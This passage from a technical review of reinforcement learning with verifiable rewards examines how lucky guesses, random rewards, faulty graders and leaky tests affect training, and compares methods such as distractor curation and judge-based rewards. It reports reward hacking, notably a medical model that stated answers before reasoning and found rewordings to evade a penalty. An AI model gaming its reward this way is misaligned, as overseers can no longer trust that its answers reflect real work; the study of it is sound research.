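| S-GRPO, e = 0.15 | 0 | 0 | +3.4 (1.5B), +1.5 (3B) |
| S-GRPO, e = 0.10 | +1.11 | −1.11 | +4.5 (7B) |
| HA-DW | +5.00 | −5.00 | +2.2 (4B), +2.9 (8B), +1.4 (3B) |

All the models were trained on MATH problems, and every method reportedly beat GRPO, whether it almost doubled the credit for a lone right answer or removed it. A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that GRPO gave such answers too much credit or too little. The models and training settings differed, so the best weighting may have differed too. Each research team also had more reason to tune its own method than the baseline. With HA-DW, for example, the average rose from 46.5 to only 47.4 with λ = 1, but reached 48.7 with λ = 1.3. Raising λ can't correct a bias related to difficulty, because it multiplies every advantage equally.

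HA-DW has the best statistical support of the three. Yang and colleagues compared it with GRPO five times on the 4B model and found gains on all five tests, ranging from 1.4 to 3.2 points, with every p-value below 0.01. In a single comparison on MATH-500, the gains were mainly on the hardest problems. This suggests that giving extra weight to rare successes can help on open-ended mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues also accept that a rare success on such problems usually reflects sound reasoning.

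HA-DW's lead over GRPO shrank from 2.2 points to 0.6 when Yang and colleagues flipped the rewards for a random subset of hard prompts and trained the 4B model again. GRPO's average fell from 46.5 to 43.5 and HA-DW's from 48.7 to 44.1. The researchers don't report repeated runs for this test, and a flipped reward differs from a lucky guess, but the result fits the idea that extra weight on rare successes helps only when most of them are real.

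## Training runs in which chance decides part of the reward

Flipping rewards lets researchers set how much of the credit comes from luck, which they cannot do with guesses. Other experiments have used coin tosses as the whole reward, tools that fail at random, and test suites that accept some wrong programs. The results of these experiments apply only partly to guessing, because their errors come from outside the policy, whereas training can change how often and how well the policy guesses.

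### Rewards from a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the verifier with a random reward, giving each rollout a 1 with probability one half, whatever its content. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps. Its score on MATH-500, initially 49.4%, rose by 21.4 points. The gain was 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers and 24.1 points when they rewarded answers that matched a wrong label.

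A coin toss gives every kind of rollout the same chance of reward, so the expected advantage of each is zero. This holds even if most of the rewarded answers are right, because most of the penalized answers would be right too. The high share of right answers therefore doesn't explain why random rewards work.

The coin's reward probability made little difference to the final result. Even at a probability of 0.001, the model gained 15 to 20 points. In groups of sixteen, for example, such a coin would reward at least one rollout in only 1.6% of groups. Nearly all of those groups would have a single rewarded rollout, which would get the maximum weight of 3.87. Training therefore raised the score even when almost all the credit went to single rollouts chosen at random.

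Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. The clipping ceiling is proportional to a token's starting probability, so a token that starts at 5% can gain only about one percentage point before reinforcement stops, while one that starts at 90% never reaches its ceiling. Tokens that the policy already favors therefore have more room to grow, and the average update is no longer zero. They tested this by removing the effect of clipping in three ways. One switched it off in the code, and the other two changed the batch sizes so that each batch of rollouts was used for only one update. None of these runs gave a reliable gain, and scores rose or fell by chance from one random seed to another.

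The habit that grew most visibly was writing Python code in the reasoning, which the model had no way to run. Before training, 65.0% of its MATH-500 answers contained code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. If answers with and without code had kept their original accuracies, this shift would have raised the overall score by about 10 points, roughly half the actual gain. Other changes must account for the rest, and Shao and colleagues mention less repetition as one candidate.

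A prompt can produce much of the same effect. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who reviewed several claims of this kind, argue that no one should credit reinforcement learning with better reasoning until it at least beats prompting, which requires no training.

Random rewards mostly failed on Llama3 and OLMo2, two other model families. Strengthening an existing habit, such as writing code, helps only if the habit makes correct answers more likely. The Llama models rarely or never wrote code on these problems. One OLMo2 model wrote code in 98.0% of its answers, but was right only 21.0% of the time with code and 40.0% without it.

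A policy's most common behavior on multiple-choice questions could be to answer without working through the problem. If clipping favors behavior that is already common, it could make guessing more frequent even on prompts where guessing earns no more reward than reasoning. The experiments did not test this, and the effect of clipping would have to outweigh any advantage that reasoning earned.

The results also affect how strongly a higher score supports a new method. In a lay summary of *Spurious Rewards*, the researchers recommend testing methods on several model families and including a random-reward run as a control. The comparisons of advantage formulas relied mostly on Qwen models, so such a control would help separate the effect of a new formula from gains that almost any training would produce.

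### Competing explanations for the gain

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination rather than clipping. On this account, Qwen's earlier training data included test problems, and random rewards help the model recall them. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions postdate the models' training data, rewards based on something other than correct answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This fits the contamination account, although the exam is also harder than MATH-500.

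*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the network layers involved in such recall. It treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. The method may help show how the new answers arise, but it provides little independent evidence of contamination because it assumes that those answers came from memory.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, derive limits on the effect of clipping and argue that it does not provide a meaningful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes the policy's outputs less varied but does not by itself improve them. They report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well as Qwen, and propose that randomly rewarding wrong answers does less harm to a model that mostly answers correctly. They also cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent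 gain and sometimes lowered scores.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, use random rewards to find out what a model can already nearly do. They prove that a coin toss passes on no information about which answers are right, so any improvement must draw on the model and its input. They tested checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its training, using synthetic arithmetic problems that it could not have memorized:

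- After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 0.4 points and random rewards by 0.5.
- At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised it by 79.5 points from 2.5%, but random rewards by only 4.3.
- After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, a later stage with more task-focused text, random rewards raised it by 26.8 points from 13.5%.

Another experiment trained the last two checkpoints on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards. When the rollouts came from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When they came from the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 and the later one 13.7. Chen and colleagues' account cannot fully explain the differences between the checkpoints, because both received the same accidental rewards for wrong answers.

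Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. In one run, the score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no recorded score exceeded 23%. A prompt can evidently bring out a useful way of answering even when it contains no problem to solve.

However, these gains were erratic. At the mid-training checkpoint with the average gain of 26.8 points, four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four on average gained almost nothing or got worse. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. This variation may be why Shao and colleagues found no benefit for OLMo2. It also shows how much chance alone can change a policy when the reward favors no behavior over another.

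The verifier still checks a guessed answer, so a policy that guesses can learn that option C is right more often than B, that one shortcut works better than another, or that reasoning beats guessing. Random rewards remove these incentives because nothing the policy does changes its chance of being rewarded. Training with random rewards can therefore show how rewards unrelated to the answer strengthen old habits, but not whether guessing would win against reasoning.

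### Tools and graders that fail at random

Search agents and other models that use tools face another kind of luck, because a good plan can fail when a tool breaks. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to handle customer requests in a simulated office. The model could look up orders, issue refunds and use eleven other tools. In some runs, each eligible tool call had a 25% chance of a fault, such as a temporary error, an outage or out-of-date data. In others, the tools worked but the grader marked 10% of successful attempts as failures.

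Sakib measures the share of luck by splitting the variance of the reward. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time under one set of faults and 30% under another, and the two are equally likely. Its overall success rate is 60%, so the total variance of the reward is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each success rate differs from the average by 0.3, so the faults account for 0.3² = 0.09 of that variance. The share of luck is 0.09/0.24, or 0.375.

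Sakib estimated the luck share for the trained agent by drawing eight sets of faults for each of 16 tasks and running the agent eight times under every set. In the six training runs with tool faults, the luck share rose from between 0.33 and 0.38 at the start of training to between 0.44 and 0.53 by the end. Sakib chose the fault rates to make the effect of luck noticeable, so these figures do not estimate how much luck affects agents in ordinary use.

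This measure would miss lucky guesses. If a policy picks blindly among four options and the grader makes no errors, the reward varies only because the policy's choices vary, so the luck share is zero even though every correct answer is a lucky guess. Sakib notes that the remaining variance is "not pure skill", since it also includes how the policy responds to particular faults.

#### False contrasts

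Random grader errors can create advantages in groups that deserve none. If all eight rollouts in a group succeed and each has a 10% chance of being marked a failure, the chance that the marks differ is 1 − 0.9^8 − 0.1^8, or 57%. In the training runs, 2,080 of 3,726 such groups (55.8%) had differing marks. When the grader wrongly failed one of the eight, that rollout got an advantage of −2.47 and the other seven got +0.35. (The penalty is slightly smaller than the 2.65 given earlier because this trainer computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G.)

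Sakib's remedy gives every rollout in a group the same random events. The simulator ties each event to a tool, the record involved, and the number of times the agent has tried that action. If the first attempt to cancel an order fails in one rollout, the same attempt fails in the others too. The rollouts can still take different actions and recover in different ways. For grader errors, the simulator makes one draw for the whole group, so either every success counts or none does. With this pairing, none of the 3,989 groups in which every rollout succeeded had differing marks.

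Pairing also makes comparisons less noisy under tool faults. It removes the luck share from the variance of the difference between two rewards, so a luck share of 0.375 means that variance falls by 37.5%. But more groups have nothing to compare, because 52% to 54% of paired groups had identical rewards, compared with about 13% of groups with independent faults. Sakib also constructs a case in which pairing reduces the variance of reward differences by 9% but more than doubles the variance of the resulting update. At the eight checkpoints Sakib examined, pairing lowered the main estimate of the update's variance by 21% to 30% for grader errors and 40% to 63% for tool faults.

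#### What the agent learned

Sakib registered the criteria for success before seeing most of the results, and disclosed that one of the fourteen runs was already complete. The main measure was the agent's average success rate over training, from 0 to 1. To pass, pairing had to raise this rate by at least 0.03 on average and improve it for all three random seeds. The results under tool faults were as follows.

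| Seed | Paired | Independent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.641 | 0.587 | +0.054 |
| 1 | 0.621 | 0.623 | −0.002 |
| 2 | 0.626 | 0.567 | +0.059 |
| Average | 0.629 | 0.592 | +0.037 |

The average gain was large enough, but the result missed the criterion because seed 1 had a slightly negative gain. The 95% interval, from −0.004 to +0.078, also includes zero. At the end of training, paired agents succeeded on 66.8% of test attempts under faults and the others on 61.8%, and every seed showed a gain. This suggests a benefit, but three seeds are too few to establish it.

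When the grader made errors, the difference over training was only +0.003. Final success was 89.4% with pairing, 88.0% without it and 89.9% when the grader made no errors. False contrasts in more than half of the all-correct groups therefore did little visible harm. The comparison is rough, because the error-free figure comes from two seeds and the software and hardware varied between some runs. Repeating a run on different hardware once changed the main measure by 0.05.

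The small effect makes sense because the errors hit successful attempts at random and never rewarded a failure, so good attempts still earned more on average. Guessing produces the opposite error. It earns credit without skill, and an unskilled policy can earn that credit again by guessing again. Pairing would not remove this error, because each rollout in a group still samples its own answer. On a multiple-choice question, some rollouts would still pick the right letter and others the wrong one.

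### Test suites that accept wrong programs

In training on programming tasks, the verifier runs each program against tests. If the tests miss a bug, the verifier accepts the same wrong program every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether such errors damage training. These errors are closer to guessing than random grader errors are, because the policy's choice of program determines whether it earns the undeserved reward.

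Zhang trained the model Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 Python tasks from the MBPP collection. Half the runs used the original tests, about three per task, and the other half used a separate set of about 105 per task. Each version had five random seeds, with 400 steps per run, and everything else was the same. Zhang then scored both sets of models on 292 other tasks, using the larger test sets. Before the experiment, Zhang registered that a difference below 1.5 points would count as small.

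The models trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained with the weaker tests, and the upper limit of the one-sided 95% interval was 0.75. Both versions improved on the untrained model. The weaker tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 points, so a developer watching only the reward would have overestimated the model's ability.

Some of the extra reward went to correct programs. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests and judged 47.57% to be wrong, with an interval of 36.4% to 60.5%. In many other cases, the stricter tests were at fault because they rejected correct code or used invalid inputs. Still, in 11.9% of the groups where any program passed the original tests, every passing program failed the stricter ones, so those programs received all the positive advantage.

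The policy did not appear to learn to exploit the weak tests. Programs that passed only the original tests made up 14.5% of rewarded rollouts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no clear trend. Zhang could predict where they would occur by sampling 16 programs per task from the untrained model, with a rank correlation of 0.80 between the predicted and observed shares. For the most persistent errors, the untrained model had usually produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that the tests rewarded mistakes the model was already making before training.

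Two other small models gave similar results, and the share of groups where only doubtful programs passed did not grow in longer runs of 800 steps either. For one of those models, though, the test was too imprecise to rule out a modest increase. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests fell in one model, as Rad and colleagues' theory predicts, and stayed roughly flat in the other two.

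These results contrast with those for the planted "python" trigger, which came to dominate the model's responses, probably in part because the trigger worked on every prompt. A wrong program that passes weak tests usually works on only one task, so a reward for it teaches the model little that it can use elsewhere. A blind guess earns reward much less reliably than either, but the habit of answering without working through the problem applies to every multiple-choice prompt. Guessing could therefore cause larger losses than the small ones seen with weak tests.

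## Training runs that make questions harder to guess

*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026) trained models directly on multiple-choice questions, so it could show what happens when a model earns credit for picking the right letter, which the MATH runs by Wang and colleagues could not. It varied how easy the answers were to guess by changing only the distractors, keeping each question and its right answer fixed.

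They start from the chance that a rollout with wrong reasoning still ends in the right answer:

(1 − w)s + w/n

Here n is the number of options, w is the weight of random guessing, and s is the chance of choosing the right option when the choice isn't random. Weak distractors make s high, because even flawed reasoning is often enough to rule them out. Strong distractors match the results of likely mistakes, so flawed reasoning tends to lead to one of them, which makes s low. The table uses illustrative values, with w = 0.5 throughout.

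| Options | Purely random pick | Weak distractors (s = 0.8) | Strong distractors (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 30% |
| 4 | 25% | 52.5% | 17.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 45% | 10% |

With these values, wrong reasoning is rewarded less often on a two-option question with a strong distractor than on a ten-option question with weak ones. The usual guess rate of 1/n covers only the random part. Guo and colleagues don't estimate w or s, and many pairs of values give the same total, so the formula is useful for choosing what to vary but does not predict a result.

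It also groups failed derivations with guesses, so it hides cases where a strong distractor makes reasoning less likely to succeed than a random guess.

### The number of options

The first experiment used MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject test in which most questions have ten options. Guo and colleagues took 9,417 ten-option questions, set aside 1,413 for testing, and made versions with two, four, six and eight options by removing wrong options at random. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct on each version and tested every trained model on all five versions, including the original.

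Although the algorithm is described as GRPO, the runs calculate advantages with RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. They therefore test whether guessable questions do harm, but not whether GRPO's extra weight on rare successes makes that harm worse.

| Options in training | Llama, 2-option test | Llama, 10-option test | Llama, average of five tests | Qwen2, 2-option test | Qwen2, 10-option test | Qwen2, average of five tests |
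|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.27 | 52.44 | 63.06 | 77.61 | 46.66 | 58.86 |
| 4 | 79.95 | 56.19 | 65.46 | 72.15 | 48.57 | 59.20 |
| 6 | 79.57 | 57.87 | 66.06 | 71.17 | 49.68 | 59.08 |
| 8 | 76.76 | 58.17 | 65.89 | 67.68 | 48.37 | 57.22 |
| 10 | 76.98 | 58.61 | 65.78 | 68.68 | 50.07 | 58.75 |

Llama scored highest on each test after training on questions with as many options as the test had, and Qwen2 did so on three of the five tests. This suggests that a low guess rate was not what mattered most, since ten-option training should then have produced the highest score on every test. On two-option questions, the Qwen2 model trained with ten options scored almost 9 points below the one trained with two. Averaged over the five tests, Qwen2's score hardly depended on the number of options in training. Llama's average was about 3 points lower with two-option training, but training with more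 than four options raised it little.

The guess rate may still have had some effect. After putting the scores on a common scale, Guo and colleagues found that training with too few options lowered scores more than training with too many, as one would expect if a high guess rate did some harm in addition to the mismatch.

Part of the mismatch comes from the models' habit of choosing certain letters. Guo and colleagues spread the right answers of the ten-option test evenly over A to J and recorded which letters the models chose. After two-option training, both models chose A and B far too often, because no other letter had ever earned a reward. After ten-option training, their choices were close to even. Some of the loss on ten-option tests therefore comes from this habit and is little evidence of how well the models reason.

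Adding options back recovered much of the loss. When Llama wrote eight extra distractors for each two-option training question, its score on the ten-option test rose from 52.44% to 56.12%, closing about 60% of the gap to its result with the original ten options. Qwen2 rose from 46.66% to 50.71%, slightly above its result with the original options. A training set with equal shares of all five option counts did about as well on average as the best single count, which helps when the test format isn't known in advance.

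### Two options with a strong or weak distractor

The second experiment held the guess rate at 50% and changed only the strength of the distractor. For each question, Guo and colleagues sampled eight answers from a model and measured a distractor's strength as its share of the wrong answers. They then kept only one of the nine distractors, either the strongest, the weakest or one chosen at random. Eight samples can't cover nine distractors, so the weakest was always one the model had never chosen. The scores below are from the ten-option test.

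| Distractor kept in training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 39.87% | 49.36% |
| Random | 46.66% | 52.44% |
| Strongest, as measured on the model itself | 46.98% | 53.22% |
| Strongest, as measured on DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.41% | 51.13% |

Keeping the weakest distractor lowered Qwen2's score by 6.8 points compared with keeping a random one. Keeping the strongest raised the score by only 0.3 points for Qwen2 and 0.8 for Llama, which is less than the standard error of each score, about 1.3 points with 1,413 test questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that strong distractors are critical, but these results better support the narrower claim that very weak distractors are harmful.

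The training curves suggest why. With the weakest distractor, the share of questions that the model answered correctly on every attempt rose quickly, and because such questions produce no updates, these runs had less to learn from. The model's responses also became shorter, which suggests that it was rejecting an obviously wrong option without working out the right one. That shortcut succeeds far more often than picking at random, so the true guess rate on these questions was probably well above 50%.

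A nominal guess rate of 50% did not prevent learning. The clearest evidence is from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a larger model for which Guo and colleagues also report scores before training. Training on two-option questions raised its accuracy on new two-option questions from 81.88% to 86.13%. The earlier comparison of reasoning with guessing predicts this improvement, since a policy that is already right 82% of the time earns more reward from its usual method than from guessing.

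But the improvement barely carried over to ten-option questions, where the score went from 62.63% to 62.92%. Ten-option training raised it to 67.94%. Two-option training may have mostly taught the model to choose between two options, or the letter habit may have hidden a real improvement in its reasoning.

### Replacing weak distractors

Guo and colleagues turned these findings into a method called Iterative Distractor Curation (IDC), which rewrites the distractors before training starts:

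1. Have the model that is about to be trained answer the question several times, and keep only the distractors that it chooses at least once.
2. If too few remain, ask a generator model to write new ones. Discard any that mean the same as the right answer, then let the first model answer again and keep the new distractors that it chooses.
3. Once every slot is full, write one new distractor and test it in place of the weakest. Keep it if it attracts a larger share of the wrong answers.
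4. After seven rounds of filling or replacing, choose the version with the most working distractors. If several tie, take the one that the model gets right least often. Fill any empty slots with original distractors.

In these checks, the model gives only a letter, without written reasoning. IDC therefore looks for distractors that mislead the model when it answers quickly, and a rollout that works through the problem may still avoid them. This should widen the gap in reward between reasoning and guessing. Asking for only a letter also keeps the method fast, at around 1.5 hours for about 10,000 questions on hardware that then needed 18 to 20 hours for training.

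The main experiment used MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, and averaged accuracy over five medical tests. It included three ways of removing the answer options instead of improving them.

| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 39.39% | 48.63% |
| Original multiple choice | 40.89% | 49.45% |
| Options stripped from every question | 40.83% | 50.46% |
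| Options stripped, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.89% | 50.91% |
| Questions rewritten by a language model | 40.36% | 50.49% |
| IDC | 42.62% | 51.90% |

Guo and colleagues emphasize gains from 39.39% to 42.62% and from 48.63% to 51.90%, which are measured against the untrained models. Compared with ordinary training on the original questions, IDC added 1.7 points for Qwen2 and 2.5 for Llama. When they repeated the experiment with three random seeds, IDC's averages were nearly the same. However, the averages they list for ordinary training in that repeat, 39.33% and 48.59%, are close to those of the untrained models in the main table, so the repeat doesn't establish how much IDC adds to ordinary training.

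On law questions from MMLU-Pro, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 71.05% with IDC and 68.32% with ordinary training, averaged over three seeds. The test had only about 100 questions, so the gap is roughly three answers.

The comparison with stripped or rewritten questions also gives IDC an advantage, because four of the five tests are multiple choice and Guo and colleagues found that a model does better when the training format matches the test. On the fifth test, PubMedQA, which they treat as short-answer, Llama scored 77.6% with IDC and between 78.3% and 78.8% after training without options. Qwen2 still did best with IDC on PubMedQA.

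IDC can also create faulty questions. For 222 of 5,000 questions checked, the generator at least once produced a distractor equivalent to the right answer, such as "thiamine" where the answer was vitamin B1. The filter removed those, but it is instructed to flag only distractors that completely match the answer in meaning. A defensible distractor, such as a second reasonable treatment, could pass, and it might look strong because the model has good reason to choose it.

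The strength estimates are noisy too. In one example, about a heart murmur, the model answered the original question correctly every time. IDC's final three distractors are supposed to be new and effective, but they are identical to the original three. Either the example contains a printing error, or the model did not choose these options in one sample and chose them by chance in another.

#### Fewer lucky answers, similar accuracy

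Guo and colleagues also estimated how often responses reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the responses, and people checked its judgments. The rate fell from 24.1% of responses on two-option questions to 9.5% on ten-option ones. In a separate comparison on MedQA, IDC lowered it from 26.0% to 11.0%. These are shares of all responses, and models give fewer right answers of any kind on harder questions. If accuracy was about 79% with two options and 54% with ten, as it was for the trained models, the share of right answers reached through flawed reasoning fell from about 31% to 18%.

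That is still a large reduction in undeserved credit, yet Qwen2's average over the five tests was almost the same after two-option training (58.86%) as after ten-option training (58.75%). Llama's average was 2.7 points higher with ten options. The amount of credit that goes to flawed reasoning evidently doesn't predict well how much accuracy a training run will lose.

### Removing the options

Several developers have avoided the problem by not training on multiple-choice questions. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) excluded multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions from the training of Moonshot AI's reasoning model. It also asked a model to guess the answer to each remaining question without written reasoning, and removed the question if the model was right within eight attempts.

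This screen removes a question with probability 1 − (1 − g)^8, where g is the chance of guessing correctly on one attempt. If the model guessed blindly, the screen would remove 90% of four-option questions, 32% of questions with 21 equally likely answers and under 1% of those with a thousand. Real guesses are not uniform, and the screen has the advantage of reflecting the guesses a model actually makes, whereas sorting the MATH answers by form showed only which answers it could guess. For example, if a model answers "2" on a fifth of its attempts, the screen will remove 83% of the questions whose answer is 2. The screen also removes questions that the model can solve or recall without writing anything down, but those are probably of little use for teaching reasoning.

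According to *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), ByteDance instead converted its multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank or short-answer questions to rule out guessing. It also altered mathematics problems so that the answers were whole numbers where possible. Whole numbers are easier to check, but small ones are also easier to guess, so the second change may undo some of the benefit of the first. For its own test, BeyondAIME, ByteDance avoided trivial answers such as numbers that already appear in the problem.

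Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested the conversion of multiple-choice questions to open ones most directly, in *Nemotron-CrossThink*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on a mixture of mathematics and general questions, once with some questions in multiple-choice form and once with the options removed. The average score over seven tests was 55.66% with the mixed formats and 56.87% with open questions only. They attribute the 1.21-point gain to removing the advantage of guessing.

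The details partly support them. The five tests outside mathematics rose by 0.8 points on average, even though some are multiple-choice and training without options should have hurt performance on those. But more than half of the total gain came from the two mathematics tests, whose open format matches that of the training questions. The conversion also discarded questions that make no sense without their options, so the two runs did not use quite the same set of questions.

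Such results are also sensitive to answer format. In another pair of runs in the same work, the average was 54.50% when the model had to answer with only the option letter, and 53.30% when it had to give the letter and the full text of the option. This difference is almost as large as the one from removing the options, even though the guess rate was the same in both runs. Akter and colleagues attribute it to the verifier, which required an exact match and so rejected correct choices that the model had worded slightly differently.

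The results of multiple-choice training also vary. Akter and colleagues trained a model separately on two collections of multiple-choice questions. Its score on MATH-500, initially 48.3%, fell to 22.0% with the training questions of MMLU, an older test of academic knowledge, and rose to 54.2% with questions they had generated themselves. The format alone can't explain these opposite results, though the collections differ in much besides their distractors.

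#### What conversion costs

Removing the multiple-choice options makes answers harder to guess but also harder to check. A program can compare option letters without error, but free text needs either a strict rule or a model as judge. Akter and colleagues used a strict rule and kept only open questions with answers of at most ten words. ByteDance used a model. On 456 hand-labeled answers, chosen because this verifier handled them unreliably, it was right 82.7% of the time. A second verifier that reasoned before judging reached 99.3% but needed far more computation.

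Conversion also loses information. "Which of the following is a fruit?" has no single answer without its list, and a question that asks for the best treatment may have several good answers. Guo and colleagues warn that a model that rewrites questions may change their meaning. They also consider the distractors valuable because experts wrote them to expose particular confusions. In their medical experiment, stripping or rewriting the questions raised Llama's score by 1.0 to 1.5 points over the originals but did not help Qwen2. Conversion therefore seems a reasonable choice where answers are short and easy to check, but not a clear improvement elsewhere.

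### Reports from medical training

Medicine has many exam questions but few other answers that a program can check, so developers of medical models have trained on multiple choice despite the risk of lucky guesses. Two teams reported their observations, but neither ran a controlled test of guessing.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Med-RLVR*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on MedQA questions with more than four options. At first its responses did not follow the required format, then they became wordy, and then more concise. In a fourth stage, which the researchers call "Direct Answer Hacker", the model named the answer at the start of its reasoning section and drastically shortened the rest. Later it put its reasoning before the section meant for it, and finally it returned to brief reasoning inside the section, though some responses still used the shortcut.

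When a rollout states the answer first, the model can't have reached it through the explanation that follows. The answer may not be a guess, since the model may know the fact, but the reward gives the model no reason to write out any work. When Zhang and colleagues penalized answering first, the model found other wordings that gave the answer away early. Penalizing wrong answers made answering first more common and slightly lowered accuracy. They used Proximal Policy Optimization, not GRPO, so comparing rollouts within a group can't have caused the behavior.

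The trained model nevertheless scored about 8 points higher on health questions from MMLU-Pro than a model that learned from the same questions by imitation, and about the same on MedQA. The imitation model had learned to answer without reasoning, so part of the difference may come from being allowed to reason at all.

Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025), in *Gazal-R1*, used GRPO to train a 32-billion-parameter model on medical multiple-choice questions alone. They report that the model could reach the right letter through illogical or factually wrong reasoning, which they blame on guessable answers and a reward that ignores the reasoning. They quote a figure from other research, that up to 51% of responses may be wrongly validated, but give no rate for their own model.

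Their reward may have contributed to the problem, because it gave more credit for a correct answer when the response was short. Even so, accuracy improved on three of four medical tests. Compared with the same model before reinforcement learning, scores rose by 2.3 points on the medical part of MMLU-Pro, 2.0 on PubMedQA and 0.2 on MedQA, and fell by 0.4 on MedMCQA. Adly and colleagues rewarded correct answer letters, so their reward could not measure whether the clinical reasoning had improved as well.

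## Training runs that reward sound reasoning rather than the answer alone

Making questions harder to guess reduces the number of lucky guesses, but a guess that still succeeds earns as much as a derivation in the same group. The advantage formulas compared earlier can't separate the two either, because both rollouts receive the same reward. Separating them requires information that the final answer does not contain.

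*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about wrong responses that a verifier accepts, proving that no controller relying only on the training record can guarantee fewer of them while preserving correct responses. If a designer counts unsound reasoning as an error, as Gupta and Joshi allow, the same limit should apply to lucky guesses. Researchers have therefore added a judge that reads the reasoning, new samples that test whether the model would reach the answer again, or intermediate answers that a program can check.

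### A lower reward for flawed solutions

Ding and colleagues presented their judge-based method, Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization (FAPO), at ICLR 2026. A sound rollout with the right answer earns 1, a flawed positive earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. GRPO's usual formula then turns these rewards into advantages.

Early in training, a group of sixteen might contain two sound rollouts, two flawed positives and twelve wrong answers. The mean reward is (2 − 12)/16 = −0.625. The average squared reward is 14/16 = 0.875, so the standard deviation is √(0.875 − 0.625²) = 0.696. A flawed positive has a reward of 0, which is 0.625 above the mean, so its advantage is +0.90. Later, the group might contain eight sound rollouts, four flawed positives and four wrong answers. The mean is then +0.25 and the standard deviation 0.829, so a flawed positive's advantage is −0.30.

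| Sound / flawed / wrong | FAPO, sound | FAPO, flawed | FAPO, wrong | GRPO, any right answer | GRPO, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 2 / 12 | +2.33 | +0.90 | −0.54 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 / 4 / 4 | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

FAPO encourages flawed positives as long as wrong answers outnumber sound ones, and discourages them once there are more sound answers than wrong ones. It can also learn from groups in which every answer is right but some of the reasoning is flawed. With twelve sound rollouts and four flawed ones, GRPO makes no update, while FAPO gives each flawed one an advantage of −1.73.

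But FAPO changes nothing in a group where every right answer is flawed. If one rollout guesses correctly and fifteen are wrong, the only rewards are 0 and −1, so the lucky guess still gets an advantage of +3.87. This means a lone guess on a question beyond the policy's ability, which is Wang and colleagues' main example, keeps all of its credit.

FAPO does reduce what guessing earns relative to reasoning when a group contains both. Let λ be the deduction for a flawed positive, which is 1 by default. Suppose a derivation is right with probability s and always sound when right, while a guess is right with probability g and the judge always flags a correct guess. The derivation earns 2s − 1 on average and the guess earns (2 − λ)g − 1, so reasoning earns more when s is greater than (1 − λ/2)g. On a four-option question, the default deduction lowers the success rate that reasoning needs from 25%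 to 12.5%. Guessing would still earn slightly more in the earlier example with strong distractors, where derivations succeeded only 10% of the time. With λ = 2, which treats a flagged guess as a wrong answer, reasoning would earn more at any success rate above zero.

### How the judge learns to find errors

Running a large judge on every right answer would slow training down, so Ding and colleagues trained a small one. Models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered the DAPO problems, and Qwen3-32B checked each solution with a right answer three times, locating the first error, if any. Ding and colleagues kept only the solutions where all three checks agreed, and used the resulting data to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct with reinforcement learning.

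The judge can also get lucky, by guessing correctly that a solution is flawed without finding the flaw. Its reward therefore also depends on where it places the error. A correct verdict earns 1 and an incorrect one −1, but when the judge correctly calls a solution flawed, the reward is reduced by the number of steps between its chosen step and the true one, divided by the total number of steps. If the error is in step 4 of 10 and the judge picks step 7, it earns 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

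On solutions with right answers and known errors, training raised the small model's precision from 69.4% to 87.5% and lowered its recall from 97.9% to 91.4%. The trained judge was much less prone to overcriticism and did slightly better than Qwen3-32B, which supplied its labels. If these rates held during reinforcement learning, one in eight of the rollouts it penalized would be sound, and about 9% of flawed positives would keep the full reward.

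### Accuracy and soundness under FAPO

Ding and colleagues trained two models on the DAPO problems, with groups of eight, and compared FAPO with the same algorithm using answer-only rewards. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-32B.

| Test | Answer-only reward | FAPO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% |
| AMC | 85.0% | 91.6% |
| MATH | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 28.6% | 33.6% |
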